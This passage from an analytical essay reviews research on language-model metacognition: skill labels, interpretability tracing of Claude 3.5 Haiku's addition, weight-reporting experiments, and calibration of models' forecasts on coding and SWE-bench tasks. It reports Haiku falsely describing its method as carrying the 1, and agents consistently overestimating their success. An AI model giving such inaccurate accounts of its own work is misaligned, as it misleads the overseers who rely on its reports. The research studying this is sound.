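| Correct on MATH (%) | Examples from same topic | Examples by GPT-3.5's labels | Examples by GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 solves | 50.31 | 51.9 | 53.88 |
| Mixtral solves | 26.14 | not tested | 28.44 |

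Mixtral scored 2.3 points higher with GPT-4's skill labels than with topic labels. It improved in all seven topics, by between 0.2 points in probability and 4.8 in prealgebra. The overall gain is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. GPT-4 had labelled both the test questions and the examples, so Mixtral contributed nothing to the labels. It also couldn't have made a similar catalogue itself. It could label single questions, but when asked to group its labels, it put them all in one group.

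Didolkar and colleagues take this result to show that other models can understand and use GPT-4's labels. That makes the labels more useful, but it weakens the case that they reflect self-knowledge. The labels helped Mixtral even though GPT-4 has no access to Mixtral's hidden states, so they can also help GPT-4 without drawing on any knowledge of how GPT-4 itself works.

Mixtral and GPT-4 learned from similar kinds of text, so they may reason in similar ways, and a true description of GPT-4's reasoning might fit Mixtral too. The transfer result therefore doesn't rule out that the labels describe GPT-4's reasoning, but it does mean that better scores aren't enough to establish that they do.

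GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from its own labels, and Mixtral gained 2.3 from the same labels. This is only weak evidence that the labels suit GPT-4 especially well, because which model gained more depends on how the gain is measured. As a share of the score with topic labels, the gain was 7% for GPT-4 and 9% for Mixtral. As a share of the questions each model had been getting wrong, it was 7% for GPT-4 and 3% for Mixtral. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4 saw eight examples per question and Mixtral saw only four.

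The comparison of labellers is just as ambiguous. GPT-4 scored 2 points higher with its own labels than with GPT-3.5's, a gap of about two standard errors. Most of the advantage came from a few topics. With its own labels, GPT-4 scored 4.8 points higher in number theory but slightly lower in prealgebra.

Didolkar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is the better labeller, and their examples support this. One problem is to find how many ways ten senators can sit around a circular table if everyone must sit between two members of the other party. Mixtral labelled it "combinatorics", GPT-3.5 "counting_and_probability" and GPT-4 "circular_permutation_combinatorics". GPT-4's label describes the problem most precisely and would be the most useful to a human student. But GPT-4 would also score higher with its own labels if they described its reasoning. To separate these explanations, the researchers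 would have had to test whether GPT-3.5 also does better with GPT-4's labels than with its own.

### One set of labels for 3,811 models

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used one model's skill labels to assess thousands of others. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to act as a specialist in test design and name the skills that each of 9,523 questions measures. The questions came from five benchmarks covering maths, science, general reasoning, long stories with a puzzle to solve, and following instructions. GPT-4o-mini produced 13,276 different labels, and a program merged those with similar meanings into 100 skills. The researchers then used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate how well each of 3,811 language models had mastered each skill.

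Three people checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote. Each model's mastery estimates for the different skills also predicted its accuracy on held-out questions for those skills, with an average correlation of 0.73 across models.

That correlation makes the labels look more informative than they are, because a skill's questions may be easy or hard for nearly every model, and strong models do well at most skills. Arda and colleagues also compared models on one skill at a time, adjusting for each model's overall accuracy, and found an average correlation of 0.35. It was still 0.22 when they shuffled the held-back questions among the skills within each benchmark. When they adjusted instead for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks, the correlation was only 0.02. The labels sort questions meaningfully, but they add almost nothing to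 the subtasks for predicting scores.

The labels are the same for all 3,811 models, and everything the system learns about a particular model comes from that model's scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels without seeing those scores, following a prompt to describe test questions. Arda and colleagues still credit the labels to the "meta-cognitive capabilities" of language models.

Even so, a question doesn't completely determine its labels. Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini relabel 2,470 maths and science questions, with and without a worked solution. The two sets overlapped by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for two runs without solutions. Another model compared the sets and favoured neither overall. Evidently, several sets of labels can be equally sensible, depending on the solution they are based on. A model's labels could therefore reflect its own way of solving a problem,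 but we can't tell whether they do from how sensible they are.

Models may well differ in ways that such labels could describe. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, object that written skill lists put a problem in the same category whichever model has to solve it. They looked for skills in two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, by computing the directions in which each model's hidden states varied most as it processed 50,000 maths examples. In both models, symbolic calculus was at one end of the main direction. At the other end were conceptual arguments about subjects such as graphs in Llama, and proofs about strategies in games in Qwen.

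A label like "calculus" doesn't capture this difference, but neither Llama nor Qwen reported it. Kang and colleagues extracted the directions from the hidden states, and GPT-5 summarised what the examples at each end of a direction had in common. Their work is therefore evidence of a model-specific difference, but it doesn't show that the models know about it.

### Two labellers and two solvers

To test whether labels contain information about the model that wrote them, researchers need two models, A and B. Each labels the same problems, and each then solves test questions twice, once with examples chosen by its own labels and once with examples chosen by the other's. Let "A for B" be B's score when it uses A's labels. Then:

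own-label advantage = (A for A + B for B) − (A for B + B for A)

The scores in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented scores (%) | A for A | B for B | A for B | B for A | Own-label advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels suit both solvers equally | 70 | 46 | 50 | 66 | 0 |
| Labels suit their author best | 72 | 48 | 50 | 66 | 4 |

When the labels suit both solvers equally, A and B each score 4 points higher with A's labels than with B's, because A is the better labeller. If we tested only A, this would look like self-knowledge. A is also the better solver, by 20 points. Neither difference affects the own-label advantage, because each sum in the formula includes each solver and each labeller once. When the labels suit their author best, each model gets 2 extra points from its own labels. These points appear only in the first sum, so the own-label advantage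 is 4 points.

The cancellation works only if better labels raise both solvers' scores by the same amount. Suppose A scores 4 points higher with its own labels than with B's, but B scores only 1 point higher with A's labels than with its own, because B is too weak to make full use of good examples. B would then score 49% with its own labels instead of 46%, and the formula would give an advantage of 3 points without any self-knowledge. Choosing models of similar ability makes this error less likely.

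The test also needs many questions. With MATH's 5,000 test questions, the standard error of the own-label advantage would be about 1.4 points, twice that of a single score. GPT-4's labels added only 3.6 points over topic labels, so any part of that gain due to self-knowledge might be too small to detect. Comparing the four results question by question would reduce the standard error.

None of the labelling experiments by Didolkar, He, Arda and their colleagues includes all four combinations. Tang and colleagues tested all four with the longer written skills that agents use, and the same formula applies to their results. On maths, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 49.7% with its own skills and 59.7% with Qwen-3.6-27B's, while Qwen-3.6-27B scored 61.9% with its own and 62.6% with Qwen-3.5-4B's. The own-skill advantage is therefore −10.7 points, meaning the models did better overall with swapped skills. On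 spreadsheet tasks, the advantage is +29.2 points. Pairing either model with Gemini-3.5-Flash also gives a negative advantage on maths and a strongly positive one on spreadsheets.

The spreadsheet result shows that a skill can suit the model that wrote it, but this could have causes other than self-knowledge. Tang and colleagues kept a new skill only if it raised that model's score on a separate set of tasks, so trial and error could have produced the fit. The two models also differ greatly in ability. The larger model's skills raised its own score by 40.9 points but the smaller model's by only 18.4, perhaps because the smaller model couldn't carry out all of the instructions.

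Other studies of written skills leave out one combination of model and skills. In *SkillRevise* (2026), four models did better with skills revised for them than with GPT-5.5's skills. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41 of 57 tasks with the skills revised for it and 33 with GPT-5.5's. The study didn't test GPT-5.5 with the other models' skills, so its results don't show whether the revised skills suited each model or were better in general. Similarly, *CoEvoSkills* tested GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6's skills but not the reverse.

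The quality of the skills can matter a great deal. *SkillCraft* (2026) tested every combination of four models as authors and users of skills, though on only eight tasks. Claude's skills cut the number of tokens by 54% to 81%, whichever model used them. With Minimax's skills, token use changed by anything from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. Researchers who tested only Claude could easily have attributed the effect of well-written skills to self-knowledge.

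### Other controls

Simpler controls can show what else might explain the labels' usefulness. Researchers have run most of them, but rarely in the same experiment.

One way to test this is to use labels written by people, but the only ones Didolkar and colleagues tried were MATH's seven broad topics. Arda and colleagues compared their labels with a detailed human list, the American school standards for maths, and a model rated the two lists about equally clear. They didn't test which list was more useful.

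Education researchers have tested whether skill labels help predict the work of human students. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025) reports that, on 646 multiple-choice questions, experts' labels predicted students' answers better than a language model's labels did, though the margin was small once a program had merged the model's near-duplicate labels. *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) uses a model's labels to track which programming skills each student has mastered and to predict the code they will write next. Students don't share a language model's hidden states, so if these labels help predict their work, it is because the labels describe the problems.

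Another control is to choose examples by the similarity of their text. Skill labels worked better than this in the GPT-3.5 test on GSM8K and in He and colleagues' training experiments. A closer comparison comes from *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), in which a model rewrote each input as a description of the skills it required and a program picked examples with similar descriptions. This worked better than comparing the original inputs, on tasks that included turning questions into database queries. So skill descriptions capture something about the method that the wording misses, but the method a problem calls for is still a fact about the problem.

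Researchers can also shuffle the labels, which keeps the number and size of the groups but removes the labels' meaning. Arda and colleagues did this for their mastery estimates. In the experiments on prompts, the nearest equivalent is to use random examples. Didolkar and colleagues report results with random examples for GPT-4 on GSM8K but not on MATH, where the labels helped most. A study by He and colleagues tested random examples on MATH, with labels from GPT-4o-mini and five small models as solvers. The average score was 49.8% with random examples, 50.7% with examples chosen by skill and 50.8% with the same examples every time.

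### Shared knowledge can still be metacognitive

Defenders of the skill-label evidence can accept that the labels describe problems but argue that they are still evidence of metacognition. Knowing which strategy suits which problem is conditional knowledge, and on Flavell's broad definition it is metacognitive even if everyone has it. The student who uses practice essays to revise the causes of a war may have learned that strategy from a teacher, and her notes on it may help a friend. GPT-4's labels could help Mixtral in the same way. Didolkar and colleagues' definition is broad enough to include this kind of shared knowledge.

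This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 has metacognitive knowledge in the broad sense, but it requires dropping the claim that the labels reveal which skills GPT-4 itself uses, because knowledge that applies equally to every solver, including Mixtral or a ten-year-old, isn't specifically about GPT-4.

The best strategy for a problem can also depend on the model solving it. He and colleagues found that examples chosen by skill helped small models on questions that were hard for them but hurt their performance on easy ones. On easy MATH questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 80.1% right with random examples and 71.8% with examples chosen by skill.

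Qwen2.5-7B solved one problem by trying small numbers until one worked. Once it had seen examples about solving equations, it gave up on this approach after one failed attempt, tried to solve a system of equations instead, and got the answer wrong. Solving equations may be a reasonable method for the problem, but trying small numbers worked better for this model. A student who knew which method worked better for her would have conditional knowledge that she couldn't get from a classmate's notes. A model would show the same kind of knowledge if it recommended one method for itself and another for a different model, and both models did better as a result.

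## Does the procedure a model names match what it computes?

If a model labels a problem "solving equations" but gets the answer by trying small numbers, the label doesn't reflect knowledge of its own reasoning. When the model writes out its steps, anyone can compare them with the label. But much of a model's computation never appears in its text, so researchers also need a way to find out what the model did without asking it. They can now do this for a few simple tasks, and the models' accounts are right about only some of them.

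### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the ones. Six and nine make 15, so they write down the 5 and carry the 1. Then they add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and get 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced its computation and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

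Neither path carries a 1. The school method gets the 9 in the tens place by adding a carried 1 to 8, while Haiku gets it from the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to answer the sum in one word and, once it had, to explain briefly how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is a good explanation of how to add 36 and 59, and it partly fits what Haiku did, since one path combines the 6 and the 9. But the tracing found no carrying. They also traced the one-word answer and found the same two paths as for the bare sum, so putting the question in words hadn't made Haiku switch to the school method.

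Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. Its own method for adding developed as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, without anyone having to write that method down. Haiku's explanation therefore resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave plausible reasons for their choices rather than the actual ones.

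This mismatch would be hard to detect from Haiku's answers alone, because both methods can produce the same error. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model that used Haiku's method but estimated 88 instead of 92.

### What the tracing can and can't establish

A model's internal numbers are too tangled to read directly, so the researchers trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate part of Haiku's computation. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method in detail. The replacement model has 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. To find out what a feature does when the model is adding, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated it. For example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers then mapped which features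 influenced which others on the way to the answer.

Such a map describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, which the researchers test by changing features inside Haiku itself. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year is 1995, 36 years after 1959, and Haiku used the feature to predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the table of one-digit sums is part of Haiku and not something the replacement model introduced.

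Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. An untraced part of Haiku could be doing something like carrying. They also chose examples where the tracing had worked, so the examples show that a mismatch can occur but not how often it does. Haiku is also far behind current models, and it had to answer in one word. A model that writes out the columns and carries the 1 has used the school method in its text, whatever its hidden states did to produce each digit.

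In another example from the same paper, the reason Haiku gave did contribute to its choice. Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose "visual disturbances", then explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features linked to pre-eclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku's most likely question changed to one about loss of appetite, which would suggest a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

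However, a doctor who read the same case would have given the same reason. Haiku may have given the textbook explanation in both examples, and described its own computation correctly only in the one where that computation also followed the textbook.

### Weights that no textbook contains

A better test would use a decision rule that the model couldn't have read about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created 100 such rules by inventing 100 shoppers, each choosing between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The items differed in five attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. An item's score was the sum of its attributes, each put on a common scale and multiplied by the shopper's weight for it.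 The shopper always chose the item with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, and two flats are equal in everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat scores 0.9 for both area and height, and the second scores 0.6 for area and 0.1 for height. Then:

first flat: 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.9 = 36

second flat: 80 × 0.6 − 40 × 0.1 = 44

Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceiling. The researchers chose the weights at random so that few people would guess preferences like his dislike of high ceilings.

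The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing the models any of the weights. The models then made new choices for each shopper, and the researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights correlated closely with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, the models considered further choices and reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without saying which item they would take, so they had no record of their own choices to infer the weights from.

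The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new shoppers. The models had learned no special weights for these shoppers and chose what seemed likely. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the weights behind the models' choices.

| Correlation of reported with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
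|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, reports by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New shoppers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first two rows matter most. The original models, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, guessed the weights from general knowledge, and their guesses were almost useless. The fine-tuned models did much better, so their reports must have used something they had learned from the choices. Neither the skill-label experiments nor Haiku's explanation of its sum shows that a model's report draws on more than general knowledge.

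The results for new shoppers are weaker evidence, because common sense could produce both the choices and the reports. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal, it will choose the cheap one and report a high weight on price, without examining how it chose. Common sense is less likely to explain the gain from training, since training on random weights can't have given the models any. But the training may have taught them how to use the scale, including when to give negative numbers.

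In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people, too, were often highly accurate about how they chose between things like homes and films, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Plunkett and colleagues know of no correlation in people higher than about 0.8, which is not far above their models' scores after training.

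In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had models and 436 people choose between homes that differed in six attributes, then estimate how much weight they had given each attribute. In the first study, GPT-4o's estimates matched its choices significantly less well than people's estimates matched theirs. In the second study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did at least as well as people. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that models can have accurate metacognitive knowledge of their decisions, but that this ability is fairly new.

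The newer models clearly gave more accurate reports, but the source of that accuracy is unclear. These models chose by their own preferences, not by random weights, and most people want more space for less money. A model that shares such common preferences could report them accurately without knowing how it makes its own choices. Newer models may also choose more consistently, which would make their choices easier to summarize in six numbers. Repeating Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on the newer models would show whether their reports are still more accurate when common sense can't predict the weights.

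### Stored knowledge of one's own preferences

Even with random weights, an accurate report might not come from the process the model uses to choose. A model that has seen 50 of Macbeth's choices could learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, as a reader learns about a character in a novel, and then report that fact about him. In a summary of *Self-Interpretability*, the researchers mention that they later removed the characters, told the models to choose for themselves, and got similar results. Those models weren't reporting facts about a character, but they could still have learned facts about themselves from examples of choices.

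Fine-tuning might separately give the model a habit of choosing low ceilings and a stored belief that it prefers them, a possibility the researchers call "cached self-knowledge". The model's report would be accurate because the habit and the belief came from the same examples, but the habit wouldn't cause the report. If the habit later changed but the belief didn't, the model would keep reporting the old preference. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that this problem affects many experiments in which researchers change a model and ask it what changed.

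Stored beliefs of this kind would still count as metacognitive knowledge under Schraw and Moshman's definition. But their accuracy depends on the training that produced them. A model that learns to do something from one source and to describe it from another can describe it wrongly, as Haiku's account of carrying shows.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of such reports inside open models. They repeated the experiment with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. All five learned to choose well, but in this comparison only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. By the end, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of what they chose, and the researchers can't explain why.

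In a further run, the largest model made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The training included no examples of reports. So a model can perform a task well without being able to describe how it does it.

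Where the model stored its preferences may help explain the delay. A language model computes its hidden states in a series of stages called layers. Atkinson and colleagues switched off the fine-tuned changes one layer after another and found that the accurate version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use only information that is available early enough. To test this, they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 14-billion-weight model, which couldn't report its preferences when they fine-tuned all 40. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

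They also measured whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the model. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and scored how much each part of the latest fine-tuning contributed to each task. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of contributions and 0 means no relation, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. As a check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed an eighth to a twelfth as many parts as inaccurate ones to regain the same share of the effect.

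This is the most direct evidence here that some self-reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a model's reports are wrong, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some accurate reporters with low scores may be right for the wrong reason. In this comparison, all the accurate reporters started from the later version of the 32-billion-weight model and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the extra training could account for some of the difference. Shared parts also don't show that a model observes its own choices. Choosing and reporting could both draw on one stored set of preferences, as a shop assistant might use the same price list to charge customers and to answer questions about prices.

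This is consistent with the addition study, because reporting weights is different from reporting a procedure. Weights describe what a choice depends on, and researchers can calculate them from the choices alone. A model could add up a total score for each flat and compare the totals, or compare the flats one attribute at a time and keep a running tally. The same weights would describe both methods. Similarly, Haiku's report that its answer depended on both 36 and 59 could be true even if its account of carrying was wrong.

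### A catalogue of reasoning steps from hidden states

Skill labels name a method, so they are closer to Haiku's explanation than to a list of weights. Checking them across thousands of problems would require a catalogue of what the model does, made without relying on the model's own account. Kang and colleagues' directions are a start. They separated calculus from conceptual arguments, but they mostly sort problems by type. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead sorted the steps within a solution, such as setting a smaller goal, checking a result or going back to try another approach.

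The researchers first had a reasoning model write out solutions and recorded its hidden states. They averaged these over each sentence to get one long list of numbers per sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each list by combining a few patterns from a fixed set. They limited the set to between 5 and 50 patterns, so that many sentences would share each one. Sentences that rely mainly on the same pattern form a category.

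A language model then named each category by reading the 100 sentences in which the category's pattern was strongest and 100 others from the same category, and describing their role in the reasoning. For example, a category containing "Let me substitute this back in" and "Does that satisfy the first condition?" might be named "checking a result". The hidden states therefore determine which sentences are grouped together, but the names come from reading the text, as GPT-4's skill labels do.

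Venhoff and colleagues built catalogues for nine reasoning models and chose 5 to 15 categories for each. For one model with about 7 billion weights, 14 of the 15 category names matched labels written by people. When they retrained the autoencoder five times from different starting points, an average of 93.3% of the patterns in one run had a close match in another. The categories are therefore fairly stable, but they may partly reflect wording, because hidden states also carry information about the words in a sentence.

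To test whether the categories matter for solving problems, the researchers used them to steer each reasoning model's base model, the version before reasoning training. Whenever the two versions predicted different next words, a program found the category most active in the reasoning model and pushed the base model's hidden states towards that kind of step. This closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the two versions for models that had learned to reason by trial and error, but only 11% for models that had learned by imitating another model's solutions. So the categories capture something that helps produce correct answers, at least in the first group.

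Researchers could use a catalogue like this to compare a model's labels with its computation. The model would label each sentence of its own solution, and researchers would check whether the label matched the category in its hidden states. Agreement alone would prove little, because the wording of a sentence can show what it does, as when it begins "Let me check". A second model should therefore label the same sentences from the text alone, for comparison.

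Sentences with misleading wording would be the most informative. For example, a model might write "let me check" while its hidden states fall into the category for restating the question. If it labelled such sentences correctly more often than an equally capable outside reader, its labels would contain information about its own computation. Venhoff and colleagues instead aimed to find out what training in reasoning adds to a model. Atkinson and colleagues compare a model's reports with what happens inside it, but they study preferences rather than reasoning steps.

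Even a good result on this test wouldn't apply directly to skill labels. "Checking a result" can occur in any kind of problem, while "understanding_of_triangles" names a body of knowledge. Testing labels of the second kind would require a catalogue of mathematical methods detailed enough to distinguish carrying from estimating.

### What a skill label can get wrong

GPT-4's labels for grade-school problems are so broad that they could hardly be false. The label "addition" fits the problem 36 + 59, the method taught in school, and what Haiku does. A label such as "addition_with_carrying" would be more informative and a sensible way to find similar problems for a pupil or another model, but it would be a wrong description of Haiku's computation.

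The triangle question has the same ambiguity. A model could find the radius of 2 by relating the triangle's area to its perimeter. It could also reproduce a memorized answer, since the question comes from a public collection and may have been in its training text. The label "Understanding_of_triangles" is right for the question and equally useful for finding similar ones in both cases, but it would describe how the model got its answer only in the first.

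## How well do models predict their own success?

A model that can't describe how it adds may still predict accurately whether it will add correctly. Such predictions are also easier to check than descriptions of a method, because researchers only need to have the model attempt the task. They can measure a prediction's accuracy without knowing how the model produced it.

### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

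In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how confident models were of solving a task before they attempted it. They used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. The model attempted the task separately. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

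Some of these models normally reason at length before they answer. The researchers switched this off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then reported how that went. The results therefore show what models can predict without reasoning first, and some might do better if allowed to reason.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information about which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models weren't generally better at this, though more capable Claude models were less overconfident and discriminated better between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

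Barkan and colleagues had no human results for these tasks, which take people a long time. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues that used trivia and hand-drawn pictures and found that models' discrimination was about as good as people's or better. The AUROCs in that study were similar to those for coding, so modest scores are not unique to models.

### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. The earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

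The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 (2⁹) possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a run of nine. Two models that came out later got a slightly altered set. Half of the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would make nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. This design makes models easy to compare, but a model could do well just by recognising tasks that are hard for every model.

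Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, the ideal rate, and its profits had risen. Its AUROC hadn't improved, and its average stated confidence had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC rose only slightly.

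A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Suppose it earns $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. Of ten contracts, five are solvable, and the model gives them confidences of 95%, 95%, 95%, 90% and 85%. It gives the five unsolvable ones 95%, 90%, 85%, 85% and 85%. If it accepts every contract above 50%, it takes all ten and breaks even. If it accepts only those at 90% or more, it takes four solvable contracts and two unsolvable ones and earns $2. The AUROC is 0.74 in both cases because the forecasts are the same and only the threshold differs.

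Barkan and colleagues argue that the models decided rationally given their forecasts, and that the forecasts were the problem. With a chance p of success, a contract is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that forecasts an 80% chance of success should accept, because its expected gain is 60 cents. If it succeeds on only half of such contracts, it will gain nothing on average.

They support this with two checks. One is whether each model accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, allowing the level to vary with the profit so far. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. The other is whether the thresholds make sense for someone who prefers more money to less. Suppose a model that has made no profit yet is undecided at 80%. If u is the value it places on a result, then:

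0.8 × u(win $1) + 0.2 × u(lose $1) = u(no change)

If u(no change) is 0 and u(win $1) is 1, this model's u(lose $1) is −4, so it weights a $1 loss four times as heavily as a $1 gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in confidence could make them decline many more contracts.

This is weaker evidence of rationality than it looks. For the first check, the prompt asked for the forecast and then the decision in one line, so the model could have made its decision fit the number it had just written. The second check can't fail, because any threshold between 0% and 100% gives values that rise with profit. A high threshold needn't reflect risk aversion, because a model that had learned to discount its own inflated forecasts would also require a forecast of 80% before accepting a contract, and the prompt had described failing on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

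### Can a badly calibrated model be monitoring itself?

There is a good case that a model is still monitoring itself if it ranks its tasks well but overestimates its chances of success on all of them. Nelson and Leonesio's students were also badly overconfident while monitoring their learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profits support this view, since being choosier about contracts helped only because the model could already tell, to some extent, which ones it would fail.

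The opposing argument is that a thinker monitoring itself should know how well things are going, not just which things are going better than others. A fuel gauge that drops only from "full" to "three-quarters full" as the tank empties ranks the levels correctly, but the driver still runs out of petrol. GPT-4.1's discrimination improved slightly over the nine contracts, but the model earned nothing from the improvement because it went on accepting contracts as before.

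The first answer fits Nelson and Narens's framework better, because the framework allows monitoring to be inaccurate. On this view, GPT-4.1 has some monitoring but lacks metacognitive knowledge of how often it succeeds overall. Feedback can fill that gap, as it partly did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but feedback about the average can't give a model the ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures.

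### Forecasts during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one because of a technical problem. In each task, an agent tries to fix a fault in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls (commands or pieces of code that it runs), and after each one it estimated its chance of eventual success. The researchers told it in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

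For most of the ten models, estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about a task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they failed too.

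Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found even larger errors with newer models and harder software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, an agent attempted 100 tasks. A fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. In another version, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

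| | Actual success | Estimate from finished code | AUROC before work | AUROC from finished code | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's 77% therefore comes from judging work it had already completed. Its estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from one task to another.

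Oddly, all three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the solution. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that tidy code is reassuring. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a neat patch, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

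Claude Opus 4.5's estimates during the work show why calibration alone can mislead. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. The true success rate was 27%, so at some point between the halfway and three-quarter points the model would have looked well calibrated on average. Yet its AUROC was 0.52 at both points, which means it was barely better than guessing at telling which attempts would succeed. Its confidence even fell slightly further on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

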